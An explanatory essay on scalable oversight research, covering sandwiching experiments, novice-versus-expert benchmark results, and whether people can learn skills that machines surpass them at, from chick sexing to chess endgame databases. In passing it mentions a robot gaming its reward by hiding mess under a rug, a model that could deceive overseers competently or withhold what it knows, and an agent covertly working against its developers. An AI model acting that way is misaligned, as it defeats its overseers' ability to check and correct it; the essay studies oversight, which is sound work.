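# Teachable expertise gaps and capability gaps no human can close, in research on overseeing AI

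## Sandwiching experiments and what they are meant to stand for

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that develops methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the supervised task. A sandwiching experiment tests such a method on a model that is more capable than the novices who supervise it but less capable than the experts who grade the result. In this literature, the overseer is the person or weaker model that must judge or train the stronger system, and an oversight protocol is the fixed procedure the overseer uses to obtain judgments or training signals about that system.

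Researchers run sandwiching experiments to practice for a problem they expect later, when AI systems surpass every human at important work. How well the experiments prepare them depends on what the novices lack and whether anyone else has it.

### Why a less knowledgeable supervisor is a problem

Developers train language models partly by having people rate or compare the models' answers, then adjusting the models to produce more of what the raters preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If people with no medical training rate medical advice, they can see whether an answer is clear and confident but not whether the dose is right. Training on their ratings therefore rewards advice that sounds right to a lay person, and errors that no rater notices go uncorrected.

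In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 non-experts evaluated medical answers written by either doctors or a language model. They could not reliably tell the two apart. They rated AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow the bad advice. Their approval would therefore be close to useless as a signal for training a model to give accurate medical answers.

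Talking to the model does not necessarily help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and let most of them consult one of three language models. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group that used whatever it would normally use at home did better. Part of the gap arose because users left out symptoms. But users also chose poorly among the models' suggestions. Of the conditions they finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than the 34.0% of conditions the models had mentioned. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and a newer one might draw out the symptoms better, but that would not make its users better judges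 of what it suggested.

The phrase "scalable oversight" originally described a milder problem, in which the overseer has all the knowledge the job requires but too little time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. A user could judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Developers therefore rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well. The paper's remedies reduce how much the overseer has to evaluate. For example, the robot might receive its true reward on a small fraction of attempts and learn to predict the reward on the rest. That would do little for the lay rater of medical advice, who would not judge an answer better with more time unless they spent it studying medicine.

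*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) widened the term "scalable oversight" to the sense used here, which covers systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both this definition and the earlier, narrower one, and notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The evidence for these protocols therefore comes mostly from experiments, which are informative only to the extent that they resemble real use.

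### How a sandwiching experiment works

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. Her starting point was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on a vast amount of text about illness. It seemed able to give better health advice than many people on an internet forum, but when prompted with a plain question, it tended to continue the text as a random forum user might. The challenge was for people with less knowledge of illness than the model contained to get the best advice it could give, and then to find out whether they had succeeded.

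In her recipe, researchers first train a model on a task using demonstrations and feedback from experts. They then look for a process that lets less capable people match that performance. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes short functions, or people fluent in only one language might supervise one that translates between English and French.

Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol with three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it reliably or to oversee a model that does. The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task requires, but it can't be relied on to use them. The experts have everything they need to oversee the model and try in good faith to do so, and their evaluation is the upper limit on the quality of supervision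 available.

The definition of the middle party depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. They consider it misaligned if it is capable in that sense but still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. A model can be misaligned in this way without being hostile, for example if it repeats a debunked remedy because the remedy was common in its training text.

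The experts take no part until the end of the experiment. Until then, the novices may not ask them for help or use anything they have written, which in the medical case rules out both clinicians and the medical literature. The novices have only the model and their own reasoning. For example, they might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues offer this as a first attempt and do not expect it to work everywhere. Excluding the experts is essential to the design because if a method used expert data at any point in training, its success would show that experts can supervise the model, which was not in question.

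The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the novices try repeatedly to align the model and stop when they believe they have succeeded. The experts then review the model's behavior and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and have novices repeat the inner loop. At the end of the outer loop, the researchers judge whether any method of the type under study is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

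The long-term aim is to do without the outer loop. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that let novices succeed on the first attempt, with no expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. This matters because once a system outperforms the best experts, nobody is left to run the outer loop, and people discover mistakes only through their consequences, if at all.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching design in their own first experiment. Participants could chat with the model but could not retrain it, and the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests stood in for the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues concede that showing the answers removed one of the main difficulties, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to trust. Participants working with the model scored higher than both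 the model alone and their own unaided attempts, but fell short of expert level.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts steer strong models, including GPT-5, in writing the requirements document for a website. Their procedure breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks options, or says that the question is beyond them or doesn't matter to them. The expert evaluator only scores the finished document, by the share of the user's intended requirements that it meets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the average score rose from 0.359 under ordinary chat to 0.554 under this procedure.

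In the large-scale runs, however, language models played both the user and the evaluator, and Zhou and colleagues had fixed the user's intent beforehand by compiling requirements from real websites. This list of requirements replaced the expert, which makes the experiment cheap to repeat. It also illustrates a common feature of these experiments, which is that a trustworthy standard of correctness is available before the novices begin.

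### The analogy and the missing expert

Bowman and colleagues are explicit about what the novices represent. They describe the novices' situation as analogous to the one people expect to face with more capable future models. In both, the overseers have many tools, including a capable AI system they cannot trust, and no straightforward way to be sure that any particular decision is right. As a proportion:

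*novice : model = humanity : superhuman system*

In a sandwiching experiment, the novice stands in for all of humanity, and today's model stands in for a system better than any human. If the analogy holds, a method that lets non-clinicians get sound medical advice from a language model is evidence about how anyone, clinicians included, might get sound advice from a system more capable than all of them.

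The experiment also includes an expert, who has no counterpart when people oversee AI that no human can match. This is partly deliberate, since Bowman and colleagues include experts to measure the results and hope to make them unnecessary. But the expert's presence also shows that a human mind can hold the expertise the novice lacks. Clinicians learned medicine from other people, through lectures, textbooks and supervised practice, and a novice with enough years could do the same. The model also learned medicine from text that people wrote, so it can explain a diagnosis using concepts that people devised for explaining diagnoses to one another.

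A superhuman system might draw on knowledge that no human has. There might be no textbook or vocabulary for it, and there would be no guarantee that a person could follow the system's explanation if it produced one.

Cotra drew this contrast using GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. A sandwich was possible with GPT-3 because it had the potential to give better advice than some people, and a good doctor could still correct it. No group of people could form the top layer for AlphaGo Zero, because it plays better than any human and, Cotra thought, probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognize as good.

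AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, starting with random moves and playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that data from human experts can limit what a system learns from it. For comparison, they trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves of human experts. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero still defeated it within the first day of training. They took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play. An overseer who scored moves by their resemblance to professional play would have preferred the weaker player.

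Go needed no such overseer, because the rules determine who won and the result of each game supplied the training signal. Cotra therefore set AlphaGo Zero aside as a test case and recommended what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, for which nobody can write down a rule that picks out the good answers. The hard case for oversight is a system as far ahead of people at a fuzzy task as AlphaGo Zero is at Go. Cotra expected methods that worked in sandwiching experiments to have a good chance of working on systems more capable than any human expert, though she was very unsure how anyone would check.

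### Three kinds of gap

To say that nobody has some piece of knowledge leaves open whether anybody could. Three cases need separate names.

A *teachable gap* is a difference in performance due to knowledge or skill that some humans have and could teach to others. One example is the gap between non-clinicians and clinicians in medicine.

*New but learnable knowledge* is knowledge that no human had until a machine found it, but that people can understand or use once shown. AlphaGo Zero's play is a likely example. Silver and colleagues report that the program came to prefer previously unknown variants of the standard corner sequences, and a Go player can study a corner sequence from a diagram.

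*Skill beyond human reach* is performance that no human could match after any feasible amount of teaching. AlphaGo Zero's overall strength may be an example. During training, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations for each move in about 0.4 seconds, and no person could be taught to do that.

The same program can therefore be ahead of people in more than one way, so these categories apply to particular things a system knows or does rather than to whole systems. In a sandwiching experiment with human experts, the gap is teachable by design, except where the experts turn out to be unable to pass on their skill. A superhuman system might have all three kinds of gap at once, even within a single piece of work.

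How much this matters depends on the protocol. If the overseer relies on learning what the model knows, that knowledge must be learnable, but no other human needs to have learned it first. If the overseer instead divides the task into parts, the requirement is different. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current protocols assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. In difficult research, some parts are still matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether a new AI agent is covertly working against its developers. On this argument, dividing the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

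That condition concerns the overseer's judgment, not whether an expert exists. A task could meet it even if no human has the model's overall skill, and could fail it if there are many experts but they cannot agree. The existence of an expert, which separates the experiments from the case they stand for, may therefore matter a great deal to one protocol and hardly at all to another. An assessment of each protocol should establish whether it needs a teachable gap, needs a gap that people could close after a machine had led the way, or works with any gap, including one that no human will ever close.

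## What novices lack in the experiments, and how they make it up

In most sandwiching experiments, experts could teach the novices what they lack, but how much the novices would have to learn varies widely. Three multiple-choice tests cover the range. On QuALITY, novices need only another twenty minutes with a story. On MMLU they lack a textbook definition, and on GPQA they lack several years of graduate study in a science. Every question in these tests has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

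### Time, recall and training

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a reading comprehension test, by paying writers to set questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, many of them old science fiction. To find out which questions people could answer by skimming, they had five people attempt each question with 40 seconds of access to the text. On half of the questions, most of these people were wrong. When three readers had unlimited time, their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time.

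Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes with texts that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Their figure for expert performance is the same 93.5%, so the "experts" on this task are three readers with no clock running. Strictly speaking, this isn't a teachable gap at all. The researchers created it with a timer and could close it by switching the timer off. (Some debate experiments widen it by hiding the text from the judge altogether.)

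MMLU mostly tests what people remember from their studies. The benchmark, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many came from practice papers for real exams. Some require calculation or legal reasoning, but a person can answer a large share of them just by knowing the relevant term or fact. Crowdworkers with no specialist background scored 34.5%.

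The usual figure for expert accuracy on MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores from real exam candidates where they could find them, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made educated guesses for the rest. The "expert" therefore combines strong candidates in 57 subjects, and no single person is likely to match it.

GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its writers aimed for questions that an outsider could not answer even with a search engine, so extra time or a list of facts is unlikely to make up for the outsider's lack of training.

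### People, model and the two together

Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment on timed QuALITY and MMLU. They hired ten people through the data-labeling company Surge AI, five for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter language model acting as a chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
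|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

In the "best method," the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a separate scoring model rated highest. People using the assistant still beat it by about ten points on both tests. They closed a little over half of the gap between their unaided scores and the experts' scores on MMLU, and a little under two-thirds of it on QuALITY. The QuALITY comparison is slightly unfair to them because the expert score is a majority vote. Their own combined vote, weighted by confidence, came within 7.5 points of that score.

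These averages cover only four people per test. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did far better than the others without help. One scored 84% on MMLU, where the rest averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, where the rest averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

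The two outliers already had what the model was supposed to provide. One remembered the facts, and the other read fast enough that the five-minute limit was not much of a handicap. Sandwiching needs novices who are less capable than the model at the task, and these two were not, so leaving them out was reasonable. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them biases the sample and makes it harder to see when the assistant is no help. The two cases also show how much the size of a gap depends on which novices the researchers hire.

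### How participants got facts out of the model

On MMLU, participants came to trust the assistant's statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and longer chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background facts before showing it the whole question. One explained that this kept them from being swayed early by a wrong answer. Participants also asked the assistant about each option as a separate true-or-false question.

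Between these questions, participants often cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation, on average twice per MMLU question. After making a mistake, the assistant tended to give later answers that were consistent with it. At other times it too readily adopted a participant's own misunderstanding. Clearing the memory let participants check its answers by questioning it again without the earlier conversation influencing its replies.

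One question was whether a deed restriction on how buyers may subdivide a piece of farmland was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The participant had the assistant define each term and asked which definition fitted a limit on lot size, then cleared the conversation and asked the original question directly. Both times the assistant correctly answered that it was a negative covenant. By then the participant had learned enough property law to judge the answer, at least for this question.

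On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant's answers against the story. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text to confirm that the quotation was real. Even a paraphrase might mention something distinctive, such as a radium gun, that they could search for. This check works even if the model is dishonest or inconsistent, as long as the overseer can find the passage and understand it.

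MMLU participants had no text to consult, so they could check the assistant's answers only against one another and what they already knew. With its help, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy reached only 75%, and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was twice as large as when they worked alone. On QuALITY, that mismatch shrank by more than half, perhaps partly because participants could look things up in the story. But participants could be badly overconfident on both tests. When their combined vote had 99% confidence, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

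Bowman and colleagues give an example of cross-examination failing. A participant was asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment, and questioned the assistant about each option in a new conversation. In one conversation the assistant ranked laissez-faire leadership last, and in the next it called authoritarian leadership the least effective. These answers conflict, but both times the assistant ruled out the correct answer, authoritarian leadership. The participant chose democratic leadership. Comparing answers exposes a mistake only if the model doesn't make it every time, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may well repeat it in every conversation.

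For this reason among others, Bowman and colleagues do not think that chatting with a model is good enough for high-stakes use or for overseeing more capable systems. They point out that the model may have relevant information that it doesn't give when asked, and that only other incentives or examining its internal workings would reveal. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task, whereas oversight matters most on tasks unlike those in a model's training. Showing participants the answers as they went along seems to have made little difference, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the assisted work to the second.

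### What the participants already knew

The ten-point gain over the model has another possible explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on MMLU, longer conversations went with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the others. That would be enough to beat both the unaided person and the unaided model without any skill at telling when the model is wrong.

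The correlation alone isn't conclusive, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations too. QuALITY also showed no such pattern, and Recchia and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain the gain there. They then tested novices who knew almost nothing about the subject. They gave 192 people two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. After questioning the model for a median of about seven minutes per question, participants reached 71%, which is lower than they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

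This fits the suspicion that much of the earlier gain on MMLU came from participants' own knowledge. In that experiment, people alone and the model asked directly each scored 57.2%, so each could make up for some of what the other didn't know. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it agrees with a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI typically did better than either alone when the people were the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Novices who contribute by knowing things the model doesn't will have less to add with each new model.

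Some participants showed skill at oversight. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In many of the others, the model had changed its answer, or the person learned nothing useful and was lucky. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceived people competently, or one whose false beliefs were consistent.

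### Half an hour with the web

If novices lack only facts, a search engine should make up much of the difference. David Rein and colleagues tested this when they introduced GPQA in 2023. Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard for the test, gives the human results on its 448 questions. People with a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized afterward. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted access to the web and scored 34%, nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

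The science behind such questions is mostly in textbooks and journals, so the outsiders could have looked it up. An example that Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reproduces suggests why this didn't help them much. A chemist leaving a synthetic organic chemistry lab complains that "my compounds are on top of each other," and the question is what the chemist most likely means. The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities, so they travel about the same distance in chromatography, a routine technique for separating mixtures. An outsider can read about chromatography in minutes, but the question doesn't mention it. A trained chemist knows from lab work what the complaint is about, and so knows what to look up, if anything.

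Outsiders can sometimes use written knowledge more successfully than they did on GPQA. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had ten people research questions on law, surgery and Lojban for about 20 minutes each, with web search and no AI. They averaged 73% on questions with two options. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, that is 46, compared with 12 for the outsiders on GPQA. Two of the ten scored close to 90%, higher than any of the 106 participants who also saw an AI's answers. The GPQA score is low partly because the test's writers wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching. Even so, the GPQA result shows that an intelligent overseer can fail to acquire public, teachable knowledge in half an hour.

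A sandwiching experiment on GPQA would therefore be closer to the situation it is meant to represent than one on timed QuALITY. The novices could not close the gap by reading a little longer, and they might not know which facts to ask the model for. However, GPQA's experts miss a third of the questions, which makes them a weak standard for judging anyone else, so researchers would have to rely on the answer key.

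### A skill that took one page to teach

How long experts trained is a poor guide to how much a novice needs to learn. Commercial hatcheries employ people to sort day-old chicks by sex. They look for half a second at a pinhead-sized bump in the chick's genital opening. Professionals sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that, by their own account, in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The five professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) estimated that they had taken about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best.

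To find out what the professionals had learned, Biederman and Shiffrar asked a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years to circle the important region in 18 photographs. They noticed a simple difference in the circled regions. The bump was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. When they showed him a sketch of this difference, he agreed that it was the telling feature. None of the professionals could remember seeing such a diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

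Biederman and Shiffrar then asked 36 students and faculty members who had never sexed a chick to sex the chicks in the 18 photographs. About half of them spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what shape to look for, then tried again. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Those who tried again without the page fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. The five professionals scored 72% on the same photographs. After reading the page, the novices also tended to struggle with the same photographs as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the 18 photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

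In a minute, the novices learned to make only one judgment about one kind of picture. Most of the photographs had been chosen decades earlier to illustrate rare and difficult types, and professionals, who normally press on the bump to see its shape change, disliked working from pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar also derived their rule from the same photographs they used in the test, which must have favored the people who learned it. They thought it highly unlikely that the novices could match professionals on live birds, where handling the chick is also a skill.

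An overseer who has to approve or reject a piece of work needs to be able to tell good work from bad, but doesn't necessarily need to be able to produce it. The experiment shows that a skill can be taught even if the people who have it can't explain it. But somebody had to find the rule first, and Biederman and Shiffrar found it by interviewing an expert. That isn't allowed in a sandwiching experiment, where the novices would have to get the page of instructions from the model.

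### When the experts fall behind

The model scores in these experiments are out of date. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that current language models score above 90% on MMLU. Experts are estimated to score 89.8%, and the assistant that Bowman and colleagues used scored 65.6% at best. On GPQA, model scores usually refer to the Diamond subset, 198 questions that experts tended to get right and outsiders tended to get wrong. LabIndex, an aggregator of test results, gives the experts' accuracy on this subset as 81.3%. On the leaderboard that Vals AI kept until September 2026, OpenAI's o1 scored below the experts at 73.2%, its successor o3 scored above them at 84.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 95.5%. Vals AI has since retired the test because it could no longer distinguish models by their scores.

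With current models, neither test can serve for a sandwiching experiment in the original sense, because the experts no longer outperform the model. Researchers can still use an older model or rely on the answer key, but the key becomes less dependable as models' answers come closer to matching it. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid. When a model that scores 95% disagrees with the key, the key may well be wrong, and it takes an expert to find out. A novice who copies the model's answers now scores about 95%, so an oversight method is worth using only if it finds some of the few remaining errors without overturning many correct answers.

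People wrote every GPQA question and its answer, and MMLU covers material that students learn for exams, so a model can outscore experts on these tests without knowing anything that no human knows. A model that does so has combined more of this knowledge, or applied it more reliably, than the people who took the test. But researchers can no longer count on having a specialist at hand who would nearly always do better than the model.

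Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the old approach to such tests, which used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours, is obsolete. It recommends giving up at least one of these features. One option is to accept work that is hard to grade and have it judged in settings where people already judge one another, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked solutions by AI systems. This would suit sandwiching well, since it keeps the expert and brings back the fuzzy tasks that Cotra had in mind. Another option is to set problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a computer program can check. Experts have no answer to teach for these problems, so an overseer has to rely on the program's check.

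## What could put a skill beyond every human

When a machine outperforms every human at a task, nobody can play the expert in a sandwiching experiment, but people may still be able to learn what the machine knows. From 1851, chess books taught that a king and two bishops cannot beat a king and knight if the knight's side reaches a certain defensive position. A computer calculation published in 1983 showed that the bishops' side can still win. No expert had known this, but any chess player can now learn it from one sentence. Learning to carry out the win is much harder, and a leading scholar of chess endings who spent months on it had only partial success.

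Every human might lack a skill for at least five reasons, and teaching can do more about some of them than about others.

| Why no person has the skill | Test |
|---|---|
| Nobody has found it yet | Show people what the machine found, then see whether they can use it on new cases without help |
| There is too much to learn or read | Give people more time, or share the material among more people |
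| It is tacit, and people can only practice it | Give people many examples with the right answers and no explanation |
| It needs more memory or computation than a brain has | Let people use notes and a computer for storage and calculation, then take these away |
| It needs concepts that people cannot form | No direct test; this becomes more likely as the other explanations fail |

Researchers learn more from success on one of these tests than from failure. Success shows that people can learn the skill, but failure may be due to teaching that was poor or too short, or to two causes acting together.

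### Rules nobody had found and skills nobody can explain

In the mid-1970s, researchers in Illinois tried to build a program that could diagnose 19 common diseases of soybean plants, as the AI researcher Donald Michie (1985) recounts in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. A plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, worked with the team to put his own diagnostic rules into a computer, and these rules were right on 83% of 376 new cases. The team also had a computer derive rules from 307 diagnosed plants, each described by 35 features. Those rules got only one of the 376 cases wrong. Jacobsen worked hard on his own rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, then gave them up and adopted the computer's rules as his reference.

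Jacobsen could read the new rules and use them in his work, so no limit of the human brain had kept him from having them. Nobody had found them. The case was a favorable one, however, because specialists still had to decide which features of a plant to record. The computer combined human concepts in a better way and did not need to invent any. (Michie later made teaching people part of his strictest criterion for machine learning, which he called ultra-strong, and researchers have since tried to teach grandmasters chess concepts taken from the program AlphaZero.)

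Experts often have rules that they can't state. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh found that the more complex a skill was, the more experts exercised it by intuition, and that they reached the limit of what they could explain surprisingly early. Michie pointed out that experts teach apprentices mainly by setting them a carefully graded series of examples, not by reciting rules. The chick sexers had learned in much the same way.

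People might be able to learn a machine's skill only through practice. But practice requires somebody who knows the right answers, and if no human has the skill, only the machine can supply them. This is harmless in a chess endgame, where a complete calculation guarantees the answers. In a fuzzy task such as giving advice, learners would be training themselves to agree with the system they were supposed to check. Their scores would rise as they learned its judgments, including any bad ones.

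### The human window

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to win with king and queen against king and rook. Masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human, but Berliner and Day were playing against a table of about 4 million positions, computed by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs, that gave the best defense in each one. They tried many times and could not win. They wanted to know the ideas behind the defense, but Thompson couldn't tell them, and the table contained only positions and moves.

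Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* retells the episode to explain an idea of Michie's. A program can play an ending perfectly in two opposite ways. It can store the best move for every position, which takes a lot of memory and hardly any calculation. Or it can store only the rules of chess and work through every line of play to the end of the game, which takes little memory and an enormous amount of calculation.

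If the stored table were printed, anyone could look up a position and play the move listed beside it. But they would not know why the move was good, and it might even look like a mistake to a chess master. With pure calculation, anyone who knows the rules can understand the method and check that the program follows it, but no one can carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few moves and replies.

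Many other programs lie between these extremes. One might sort positions into classes by features that a player can recognize and give a move for each class. Another might divide the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so that each stage takes only a short calculation. Michie's *human window* is the part of this range where people can both understand the procedure and carry it out. He wanted researchers to find out whether each task has a human window and, if so, to build the program inside it so that a human expert could monitor the program.

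Michie was concerned with supervision, and one of his examples came from the steelmaker Hoogovens, which in the 1970s put a computer in control of a mill that rolled hot slabs into thin sheet. The results were not good enough, so the company kept the operators on to override the computer if they suspected a malfunction. The operators couldn't make sense of how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was running the line better than they could, and after they learned to hold back, they failed to step in when they were needed.

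These operators knew how to roll steel, and the program may have contained nothing that an engineer could not have explained to them. It was written to perform well, without regard for whether anyone could follow it. Alen Shapiro faced a similar problem with chess rules that computers derived from examples, which the people using them often couldn't understand. In his thesis, he had the computer build its rules in a structured way from an expert's examples, and the resulting rules were understandable and classified endgame positions correctly. When experts can't follow a program, the trouble may lie in how it represents the task, so it is worth trying another representation before concluding that the skill is beyond people.

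Michie suspected that some tasks were too complex for experts to find any such formulation. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) called these *ultra-complex domains* and defined them as so complex that either no effective human concepts exist for them or experts' brains could not construct such concepts. They attributed this complexity to the number of possible combinations, and thought there were many examples in routing, interpreting signals from many channels and controlling processes with many variables.

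Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that machines would work out the missing concepts and then teach them to human experts, so an ultra-complex domain is one that experts cannot master *unaided*. Some of these domains may contain new knowledge that people can learn, and others may require skill beyond human reach. To find out which are which, researchers have to try teaching people.

### A scholar against a perfect database

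John Roycroft edited *EG*, a quarterly magazine about chess endings, and Michie and Hayes-Michie considered him the world's foremost scholar of the subject. By his own account he was a strong player but not a master. He had already passed one test against a perfect database, playing king and rook against king and knight without an inferior move. For the next test he picked two bishops against a knight because that ending seemed too complex for an unaided specialist to master thoroughly.

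Thompson had computed the database for this ending at Roycroft's suggestion. The computation began with the positions in which White, who has the bishops, has given checkmate or safely captured the knight. It then worked backward to the positions from which White could reach one of these in a single move, then to those in which every Black move led to one of those, and so on until there were no more to add. The database covered about 250 million positions and gave, for each one, every best move and the number of moves needed to win, which was never more than 66. A person spending ten seconds on each position would need 79 years without sleep to read it all once.

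The experiment began with private study in October 1984. Roycroft could take as long as he liked and use anything except the database. He had 15 long sample solutions, a list of the 32 hardest starting positions, and books in English, German and Russian that were little help. In *EG* in 1983, he had already divided the longest wins into five phases. In the fourth, which takes White about 23 moves, he found the play at times to be of "excruciating slowness and mystery." He filled more than 200 pages with his thoughts as he studied, and declared himself ready on January 18, 1985.

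The contest ran from March 29 to April 30. Roycroft took the bishops in ten winning positions he had not prepared, and the database defended. He played against the clock and couldn't take moves back. He was allowed a second board for trying out moves, a small aid to memory that tournament players don't get. The organizers also waived the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

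He won eight of the ten positions and gave up on the other two after 70 and 69 moves, which is more than the longest perfect win requires. He measured his efficiency by dividing the number of moves perfect play would have taken across all ten positions by the number he played. The result was 38%, so he played between two and three moves for every one that was necessary.

Roycroft thought both figures crude. He would have scored higher than 38% if he had resigned the two failures immediately instead of playing on. He proposed penalizing each move by how many phases it set him back, with the heaviest penalty for throwing away the win, but the researchers objected that the phases were subjective. The two scores also measure different skills, since Roycroft had largely learned to win the ending but was far from matching the database at winning it as fast as possible. An overseer who only had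 to confirm that a position was still winning would need much less skill than one who had to say which of two winning moves was better.

The plan then called for Roycroft to have unlimited access to the database and play a second contest with ten new positions. If he now played nearly perfectly, his earlier trouble would have come mostly from knowledge that nobody had yet extracted from the database. If he improved only a little, a limit on memory or calculation would be a better explanation, though he might also have needed more time. In 1988, Michie and Hayes-Michie, citing a 1987 paper by Michie and Ivan Bratko, concluded that he could not master the entire ending but had achieved at least partial mastery. They gave no score for the second contest, so it is unclear from their conclusion how much the database helped him. The conclusion also rests on one man, and someone younger or better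 taught might have got further.

### Thirteen masters and a harder ending

Michie's group next chose an ending they thought even harder for people to grasp, king and queen against king and two bishops. The computer had again shown that the chess books were wrong. Roycroft wrote to 13 chess masters and analysts, four of them grandmasters, and enclosed one example of perfect play, in which White takes 71 moves to win from one of the hardest positions. He asked them to describe the main features of the play in their own words, and offered his five phases of the bishops-against-knight ending as a model.

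Three replied, and Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others didn't because they were awed by the problem's complexity. But people leave letters unanswered for many reasons, so the replies are better evidence than the lack of a reply from the others.

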